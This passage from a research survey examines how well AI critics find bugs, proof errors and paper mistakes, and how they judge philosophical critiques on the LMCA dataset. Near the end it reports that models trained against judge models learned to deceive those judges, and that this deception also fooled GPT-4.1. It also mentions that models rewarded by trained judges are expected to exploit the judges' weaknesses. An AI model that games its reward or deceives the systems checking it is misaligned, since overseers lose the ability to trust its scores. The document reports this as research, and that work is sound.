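The 94.2% covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and the rest may not be as good. It also overstates how useful the findings are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. These flaws are real, but reporting them does little for the software's users. In a May update, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that its model had rated as high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed that only 62.4% were that serious.

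*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, questions the program's value. It notes that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed and about 1,650 as duplicates. Comparing fixes with total findings is somewhat unfair, since most of the candidates had not yet had any human review. The ledger also undercounts the program's results, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Still, the figures show that finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them, and Anthropic describes human review as the limiting step.

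These totals leave out the flaws that the models missed, and curl's experience suggests there can be many. In late August 2026, Stenberg announced that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that Aisle, the security company where Fort works, then ran its own system on the code and sent curl 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

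Fort presents this as a six-to-zero victory, which is unfair to the other tools because curl had already fixed the flaws they found earlier. But the result does show that two leading systems reporting no flaws was poor evidence that the code was sound. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the company's total at 35 published vulnerabilities over roughly a year. Stenberg announced in October that curl's next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity.

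### Google's feedback on unpublished papers

In November 2025, Google offered automatic feedback to authors who were about to submit papers to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Only the authors saw the feedback. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report that 97% of the respondents who agreed to have their answers published found it helpful. One of them said it had exposed an "embarrassingly simple bug" that made a proof entirely incorrect and that the authors had missed for months.

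Google repeated the trial in January 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for both conferences.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
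| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a significant gap in their theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Nearly all the STOC authors wanted to use the tool again, although only a little over half found its feedback mostly factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common problems. Their enthusiasm is still reasonable, because they knew their own proofs well enough to dismiss bad comments and received one report before a deadline rather than comments every working day. If one comment in twenty saves a paper from a fatal error, reading the other nineteen is worth the time, so users can be highly satisfied with a tool even when its precision is low.

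The last row is better evidence of accuracy than the first two because it counts authors who spent more than an hour fixing an error the tool had found, and authors have little reason to imagine mistakes in their own proofs. The conferences are not directly comparable, though. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the ICML figure covers only authors whose papers contained theory.

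The retrospective also reports that 73.3% of 869 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, compared with 90.7% of 733 in the later paper. The two figures may be based on different respondents or different groupings of the answers. About 4,500 papers received feedback, so most of their authors probably did not answer, and those who did may not be typical.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues also tested a later version of the tool on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and the full tool, which divides a paper into parts and checks each one closely, found 89.7%. They conclude that one automatic review of every new preprint would have caught more than half of these errors. Those reviews would also have raised false alarms on sound papers, but the test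 included none. In their example, if each review lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, a person has to read about 100 complaints to find one such error.

### Counting mistakes in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed mistakes, and a second copy removed those it classified as false positives. The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Checking each paper cost less than $0.50.

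The researchers then checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They considered 86 of these substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead a reader. In one minor mistake, a paper gave the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another paper contained a theorem that was false as stated, which a researcher confirmed with a counterexample. False alarms often came from unusual notation or errors in converting the pages to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root, and the model flagged the resulting formula.

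A counterexample is as conclusive as a reproducer is in code. For most of the other verdicts, one of the researchers read the model's explanation and decided whether it was right. A persuasive explanation could have swayed them, as in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, and they were also judging their own system.

To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers that some of them had helped to write, and the system found 60%. If a critic reports F mistakes per paper with precision p and recall r, the true number is about

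Fp / r

This gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because all 60 papers in the precision check had at least one reported mistake that the system considered substantive, and because real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. Bianchi and colleagues also report that mistakes at NeurIPS, one of the conferences, rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These figures count reported mistakes, so they show a rise in actual mistakes only if precision and recall stayed about the same.

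Recall also varies widely between systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. For all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Combining systems would also combine their false alarms, which the study did not measure.

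### Comparing the rates of false alarms

The rates in these records look low beside those in many experiments, but they count different things.

| Critic's findings | What counted as a false alarm | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code review | An engineer marked the finding as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities | A security firm did not confirm the flaw | 5.8% |
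| OSS-Scanner's reports to curl | Maintainers found no problem of any kind | 8.9% |
| OSS-Scanner's reports to curl | Maintainers found no vulnerability | 88.9% |
| Mistakes in published AI papers | A researcher found no mistake | 16.8% |

These figures are all shares of the critic's findings. Many experiments instead measure the share of sound work that a critic rejects, such as the 22% of correct hardware designs in Mahmud's test or the fifth of valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 45 faulty programs and 10 sound ones, so 18% of the programs it flags are sound. If only five are faulty, it flags an average of 4.5 faulty programs and 19 sound ones, so 81% of those it flags are sound.

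In George and Stuhlmüller's check of summaries, which is a closer comparison, about a third of GPT-4's reports of unsupported claims were wrong. The newer systems do better, as expected of stronger models. They also have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because large programs and long papers nearly always contain some real flaw that a critic can find if it looks long enough. Mahmud's critics, by contrast, had to judge short designs, half of which were correct.

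Deployed critics can also withhold doubtful findings, as Anthropic's code reviewer and the system of Bianchi and colleagues both do. This lowers the rate of false alarms but, as in Dong's experiment, also lets some real flaws through. A count of accepted comments reflects the reduction in false alarms but not the missed flaws. To measure how many flaws are missed, an operator would have to plant errors in the work or have people review a random sample of what the critic passed, which would use up some of the labour the critic saves.

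## Expert ratings of critiques where no right answer is known

A programmer can test a reported bug by running a reproducer, and a mathematician can refute a claimed theorem with a counterexample, but there is no such test for an objection to utilitarianism. Researchers who want to score critics on conceptual questions therefore have to rely on the judgement of people who have read the objections carefully. The main attempt to do this is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues described in September 2025 and have since enlarged.

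Each entry in LMCA contains a statement or argument (the *position*), a critique of it, and one or more experts' ratings of the critique. A model reads the position and the critique and gives its own ratings, which the researchers compare with the experts'. LMCA therefore mainly tests how well models judge existing critiques, not how well they write them.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

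Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Textbooks therefore teach arguments more than conclusions.

People who disagree about utilitarianism might still agree on how two objections to it compare. The objection about infinite amounts of well-being is hard to dispute but not very central. A more central objection is that utilitarianism judges actions only by their consequences. This conflicts with many people's reactions to the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, but the objection always relies on intuition.

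The 2025 version of the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions on topics that included ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Of the positions, 168 came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team had models write a large number, asked the best model judges to rate them, and chose from those on which the judges disagreed. The team also added some critiques that the judges had rated highly, whether or not they deserved it. These choices make the dataset harder for models than a random sample of critiques. Even a short critique of a short position took an expert about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

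### The seven ratings

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Meaning of a rating of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse without the claims that the critique attacks |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell exactly what the critique argues |
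| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one issue |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

A high dead-weight rating is bad, while a high single-issue rating is neither good nor bad. Correctness is the share of a critique's claims that are true. Like precision, it does not measure how important those claims are.

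Centrality measures how much of the position would be lost if the attacked claims were false. Suppose a position is that X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that attacks only X can lower this only to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3.

The experts multiply centrality by strength to estimate how much of the whole position the critique refutes. If half of the position depends on the claims a critique attacks, and the critique half refutes those claims, the product is 0.25. Averaging the ratings would not work, because a complete refutation of a trivial claim would score 0.5 despite leaving the position intact.

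Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity about which claim a critique attacks. Suppose a critic objects that a voting system fails a criterion and calls the criterion vital. The system does fail it, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater may think the critique attacks the central claim that the system has no serious faults, and rate centrality 1 and strength 0.1. Another may think it attacks the peripheral claim that the system meets this criterion, and rate centrality 0.1 and strength 1. The product is 0.1 in both cases.

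An actual entry in the dataset shows a similar effect. The position defends approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, this voter does better by voting only for A, but has to think strategically to see that. Four experts rated the critique's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products of strength and centrality ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35.

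The overall rating starts from this product, and raters then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. The rubric also has rules for cases where sensible readers might differ. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest. A critique gains no strength from appealing to authority, such as by saying that most philosophers reject dualism, or from making a point that anyone who held the position would obviously have considered already, which the rubric calls "priced in". These rules make ratings more consistent, but some are conventions. For example, a philosopher who thinks that expert opinion is evidence could reasonably object to the rule about authority.

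### An objection that blames the wrong premise

One position in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Many philosophers hold that this is impossible, and call the obstacle the gap between "is" and "ought". The argument runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

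One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept it. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim in disguise, since it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

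Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9 overall and gave it full marks for correctness. It reasoned that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the content of the belief. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong verdict without much thought. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

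Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument fails to bridge the gap, and they differ only in which premise they blame. Blaming the wrong premise is much like naming the wrong step in a flawed proof. Experts can identify this kind of logical mistake with near certainty, so their close agreement here is weak evidence of how well they agree on objections that depend on intuition or a sense of proportion.

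### Scoring models against the experts

Researchers have used several scales to report results on LMCA, and they are easy to confuse. The main one in 2025 was the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, for which lower is better. It uses only the overall ratings and compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the experts' ratings of two critiques are r₁ and r₂, with r₁ higher, the model's loss for that pair is

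- 0 if the model also rates the first critique higher
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if the model rates them equally
- r₁ − r₂ if the model rates the second critique higher.

The losses are averaged over all pairs for a position, then over all positions. Suppose the expert ratings of three critiques are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model's ratings are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Gap between expert ratings | Model's order | Loss |
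|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 | Reversed | 0.5 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Same | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.3 | Same | 0 |

The error is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. Weighting by the gap keeps the penalty small when a model reverses two critiques that the experts rated 0.45 and 0.43, where the experts' own order may be noise. The measure also ignores whether a model's ratings are generally high or low. On some other measures, a model could do well just by rating most critiques low, because the average overall rating is only a little above 0.3.

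In the 2025 test of 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. Since random ratings lose half of the average gap, that gap must have been about 0.35, so GPT-5 lost roughly 23% of the maximum and GPT-4o about 42%. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. The prompt included only the short guidance for the overall rating and left out the rubric's rules on ambiguity and authority, which may explain some of the models' errors.

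These scores are now out of date. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about a later experiment with LMCA, reports a small evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when the researchers averaged three attempts. The critiques differed from those in the 2025 test, so the difference from GPT-5's 0.080 is only a rough measure of progress.

Cooper and colleagues also used a second measure in 2025, which takes in the other ratings. For any critique that the expert found reasonably clear, it adds up the absolute differences between the model's ratings and the expert's, with these weights:

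0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

For the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from the dataset's main rater by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. These differences gave it a loss of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss on this measure too, at 0.211.

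By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 expert ratings. The research group Epoch AI defines the current *LMCA score* as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so higher is better. The ratings in the worked example have a correlation of about 0.65, for a score of about 65. Like the ranking error, this score does not change if a model halves all its ratings, but it also compares critiques of different positions with one another, which the ranking error does not.

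To get a perfect score, a model would have to reproduce the noise in the experts' ratings as well as their judgement. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use how closely the experts agree to estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85. The leading models were well below that in August, though the researchers loosely expected them to start approaching it about a year later.

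The *Conceptual Reasoning Index* is a weighted average of three tests: LMCA (60%), ACCoRD (20%) and DTBench (20%). ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, the model has to estimate the probability of A and, separately, the probability that A and B are both true, which can't be higher. An inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the right ones, but consistent answers can also be wrong. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour.

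Claude Opus 5 led the index on 10 August 2026 with 73.6 ± 2.1, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The index combines LMCA with two other tests, which can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5's LMCA score must have been at least about 56. Claude Fable 5 scored lower on the index, although it is Anthropic's better model on many other tests. It answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test can no longer separate the best models.

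| Measure | What it compares | Best possible | Random ratings or guesses | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pairwise ranking error | Order of critiques of the same position | 0 | 0.173 in the 2025 test | 0.050 (Claude Opus 4.8, small test) |
| LMCA score | Overall ratings of all critiques | About 85 | 0 | Leading models well below 85 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | LMCA and two other tests | About 91 | 0 | 73.6 (Claude Opus 5) |

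### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert ratings can also serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones. The researchers asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The model assigns a probability to each digit, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities.

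The training target for each critique was a bell-shaped distribution around the expert's rating. If the rating corresponds to a 4, the target puts the most weight on 4, less on 3 and 5, and very little on 0 or 9. Training only on the average would have let the model put half its weight on 0 and half on 9, which averages 4.5 and so is close to the expert's rating, although neither digit is.

The researchers repeated the experiment with five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets. Training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques every time. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

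Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The table shows results from one test set for critiques the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

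Lowering every rating could not explain the fall in ranking error, because it would leave the critiques in the same order, although it would also stop a model from giving worthless critiques 0.9. The 29% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary bad critiques, because the dataset's critiques were selected using model judges, and some were chosen because the judges overrated them.

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. If so, training could have taught it to mark down text that sounds model-written without making it better at following an argument. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The trained model kept its advantage, and both models gave the reworded critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five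 divisions. Longer training on one division seemed to fix this. The table shows the ranking errors.

| | Before training | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training used only 262 critiques, so a small number of expert ratings can apparently go a long way.

Rewording rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had memorised phrases, but as the post acknowledges, the model could still be relying on clues that remain after rewording. For instance, a critique that gives a detailed example still has one when translated into Mandarin. Pairs like the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would make a better test because they are similar in style and differ mainly in which premise they criticise.

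The trained judge also outputs only a number, so, like the discriminators of Saunders and colleagues, it gives a person no reasoning to check. The researchers hope to use such judges as reward models for training other models to write better arguments, but they expect those models to find many ways to exploit the judges' weaknesses instead.

### Expert agreement as a substitute for ground truth

These scores are meaningful only if the experts' ratings are worth reproducing. Most of the ratings come from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the larger version. The larger version has 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of its critiques have only one rating.

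To find out how much this matters, Cooper and colleagues compared other team members' ratings with hers. The table shows the average loss against her first ratings on the second 2025 measure, which combines all the dimensions.

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
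| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three people were closer to her ratings than GPT-5 was, so the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. But the people's losses were still about two thirds to three quarters of GPT-5's, so much of the model's apparent error may have been ordinary disagreement.

In a further test, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only because of an argument, not because others disagreed. The discussion brought their ratings closer together. Their average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before it and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169, but this comparison favours the people because their own ratings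 are part of the final average.

When raters disagreed widely, it was most often because they had read the text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. They reduced nearly all of these disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right still agreed closely on the critique's strength. Cooper and colleagues' approach predicts this, but a single case is only weak support.

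Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and the objection is that it would be strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. Another was over a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have considered this objection.

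Agreement shows that the raters apply similar standards, but not that the standards are right. The raters worked on the same project and used the same rubric, and several of them study the same subjects. If they all undervalue appeals to intuition, they will still agree, and a model that rates such appeals correctly will lose points. The estimated ceiling of 85 has the same weakness, since it allows for random differences between raters but not for errors they share. Cooper and colleagues found that clashes of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but add that other raters might have produced different results. Ratings by philosophers from rival schools would be a much harder test. If a committed utilitarian and a committed opponent gave similar ratings to objections to utilitarianism, their agreement would be hard to attribute to a shared outlook.

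Experts' standards can also change over time. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a small study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymous philosophical responses and discussed AI over three years. As they became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking. A scholar's low opinion of a model's argument might therefore reflect a raised standard rather than a flaw in the argument. LMCA's detailed rubric should limit such drift, though the team revised the rubric during rating.

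The raters could not see who had written a critique, except in some early cases, but they could often tell when a model had. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by picking up on such differences. This would matter less if every position had good and bad critiques in the same style, but in 2025 many positions had only one critique or only bad ones.

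Checking the ratings can introduce bias. Cooper reviewed the cases where her ratings differed most from those of the best model judges. This catches slips efficiently but misses any mistakes she and the models share, so the corrected ratings will tend to make those models look better. In the test with 52 critiques, where she rechecked nearly all her ratings, their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that most of the benefit came from looking again rather than from seeing the models' ratings.

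A model that can identify a good objection may still be unable to write one. LMCA can also test this second ability by having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it. The rating model first sees the rubric and the existing critiques of that position with their expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that its ratings are fairly accurate, but they do not yet include this test in the index. The writing model could also benefit from any weakness in the rating model, such as the tendency to overrate worthless model-written critiques that Qwen showed before training.

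### Other collections of rated arguments

Earlier datasets mostly contain shorter arguments and simpler ratings. Cooper and colleagues describe several that IBM built around 2020 for Project Debater, a system that debated people. Crowd workers gave a single rating to arguments of one or two sentences, or chose the better of two. Such ratings are cheap to collect in large numbers, but arguments this short leave little room for the kind of mistake in the Aunt Dahlia critique. Two other collections, DebateBench and VivesDebate, contain whole competitive debates with ratings from judges or a jury. These arguments are longer, but the ratings are for speeches or performances, and a persuasive speaker can do well with a poor argument.

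Some questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, require test-takers to identify an assumption an argument depends on or a fact that would refute it, and these questions have an answer key. Cooper and colleagues compare them to a yes-or-no version of centrality and turned a few into entries for LMCA. A right answer shows that a reader can find what an argument depends on, but the questions are seldom about philosophy.

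*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) studies how well models can reproduce human rankings by comparing arguments two at a time. It combines the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a score s so that the probability of argument i beating argument j is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

An argument whose score is one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Comparing arguments avoids having to decide whether an objection deserves 0.4 or 0.5, and LMCA's raters also found it hard to justify small differences in that range. But a ranking alone can't show whether the best objection is any good.

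Models match experts more closely when the experts have already specified what to look for. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, judges decide whether a response meets each of the criteria that experts wrote for the task. On 101 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with kappa scores of 0.60 and 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. But on LMCA in 2025, GPT-5's ratings were further from the main rater's than her colleagues' ratings were. Much of this difference is probably because a judge in *PRBench* looks for points that an expert has already listed, while a judge in LMCA has to decide how much an unfamiliar objection damages a position.

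## Whether skill at checkable critique carries over

Developers train critics mostly on code and mathematics, where tests and answer keys make rewards easy to compute. If the resulting skill carries over to conceptual questions, developers could get critics for philosophical and strategic arguments with little extra work. If it doesn't, they will need many more expert ratings like those in LMCA. Most of the evidence is indirect, because experiments have tended to test critics on ordinary assistant tasks or score answers instead of critiques.

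### From code and mathematics to other tasks

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, which was trained mainly on bugs planted in code, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data. They chose answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them for tasks other than code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings.

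The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a serious flaw. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers would get a low rating on a second look, and that CriticGPT flags 200 answers, including 48 of those 60. Then 24% of the flagged answers would get low ratings even if nobody saw a critique. CriticGPT would have usefully picked out suspect answers outside code, but its critiques would not have helped reviewers notice the flaws. CriticGPT may also have flagged answers almost at random, with its critiques persuading reviewers to lower their ratings whether or not the flaws were real. Hiding the critiques from half of the reviewers would separate these effects.

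Even a clear result would not show that training on planted bugs was responsible. CriticGPT started from the same pre-trained model as ChatGPT, its reward model also learned from ordinary ChatGPT ratings, and the comparison did not include ChatGPT as a critic. Many flaws in assistant answers, such as a wrong date, are also easy to check. The reward model's scores were still somewhat informative. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques it scored highly, they caught more problems and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

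Training a model to write critiques, mostly of mathematics, may also improve its ordinary conversation. Wang, Yue and Chen drew their training questions from a collection that is 65% mathematics and only 4% humanities. Learning to write critiques raised their model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 by a judge model, from 4.79 to 6.49. Versions trained to imitate answers instead reached at most 5.41. The model could have picked up GPT-4o's conversational style from its critiques, but imitating GPT-4o's own answers gave only 5.38, so style is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On a test of whether replies follow exact instructions, the advantage over imitation almost disappeared (0.335 against 0.328). MT-Bench also includes some mathematics and coding questions, and it scores replies rather than critiques, so the result is little evidence about whether the model became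 a better critic.

*Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on self-correction, reports a loss where Wang, Yue and Chen found a gain. In its experiments, two methods that reward only checkable correctness, one of which trains models to correct themselves, lowered a model's average score on creative writing and role-play. They ended at 7.45 and 7.41, compared with 7.59 for training on people's preferences and 7.57 for the paper's own method. The gaps are small, and a judge model gave these scores too.

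Critics seem to transfer between checkable tasks. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), two critics learned from results on multi-step factual questions, then advised agents on customer service and research tasks without further training. The first critic raised the average success rate in all six combinations of task and model, and raised the largest model's success on retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%. The second raised the average in five combinations, but lowered the largest model's success on research questions from 48.8% to 44.5%. These tasks cover very different subjects, but a program can score the outcomes of all of them, which isn't true of conceptual questions.

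### Reasoning on LMCA

LMCA offers a closer test. Many models can reason at length before answering, in a "thinking" mode that developers train largely on mathematics and code. If that training carried over, thinking should help models judge philosophical critiques. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with thinking on in one member of each pair and off in the other. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, far smaller than the uncertainty of roughly 0.02 on each score.

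Their best guess was that training on easily verified answers doesn't generalize to conceptual issues. But the prompt asked every model to write out some reasoning, so the experiment compared ordinary reasoning with more of it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 2026 results that compare written reasoning with none. The table shows ranking errors, so lower is better.

| Model | What changed | Error with less reasoning | Error with more |
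|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking switched on | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking switched on | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking switched on | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | Written reasoning instead of a bare number | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Written reasoning instead of a bare number | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error by almost a quarter. This is compatible with the 2025 result, since a short analysis may provide most of the benefit and a longer one little more. Opus 4.8 is also a newer model, and its developers may have trained its reasoning on a wider range of tasks. The evaluation was small, and neither experiment isolates the effect of training on mathematics and code. To measure that effect, researchers would have to test the same model on LMCA before and after such training.

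Other results in the 2025 test make the guess less convincing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had an error of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, a model without a thinking mode that OpenAI released in the same week, had an error of 0.127. The two models differ in other ways, but o3's training evidently did not prevent it from judging arguments well. Cooper and colleagues had also worried that training models to please users, or not to question widely accepted ideas, might make stronger models worse at philosophy, but stronger models generally did better.

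Models may also have more of this skill than they normally use. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* concludes that models are "pretty under-elicited on conceptual reasoning", because a few hundred expert ratings improved Qwen so much. If so, transfer depends partly on getting a model to apply what it has already learned. The paper's conclusion assumes that Qwen did not just learn clues specific to LMCA's critiques.

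### Using critics to train models on open-ended tasks

Developers already rely on some of this skill carrying over. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained a model on tasks such as creative writing. The model acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria, and its preferences serve as the reward. Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training with results from checkable tasks, on the theory that this will also keep its more subjective judgments accurate.

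The report credits the method with broad improvements, including in creative writing and complex reasoning. But Moonshot changed many things at once, so measuring the effect of the updates would require training the same model without them. The updates can directly correct a critic that accepts a wrong calculation, but not one that prefers florid prose, because no checkable task penalizes that preference.

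In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring give better rewards on open-ended tasks. They treated the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth and trained smaller judges to predict them, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used each judge to train other models.

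Models trained by judges without reasoning kept earning higher scores from those judges but eventually earned lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained by the best reasoning judges earned high scores from both. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the highest-scoring models had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred one small model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

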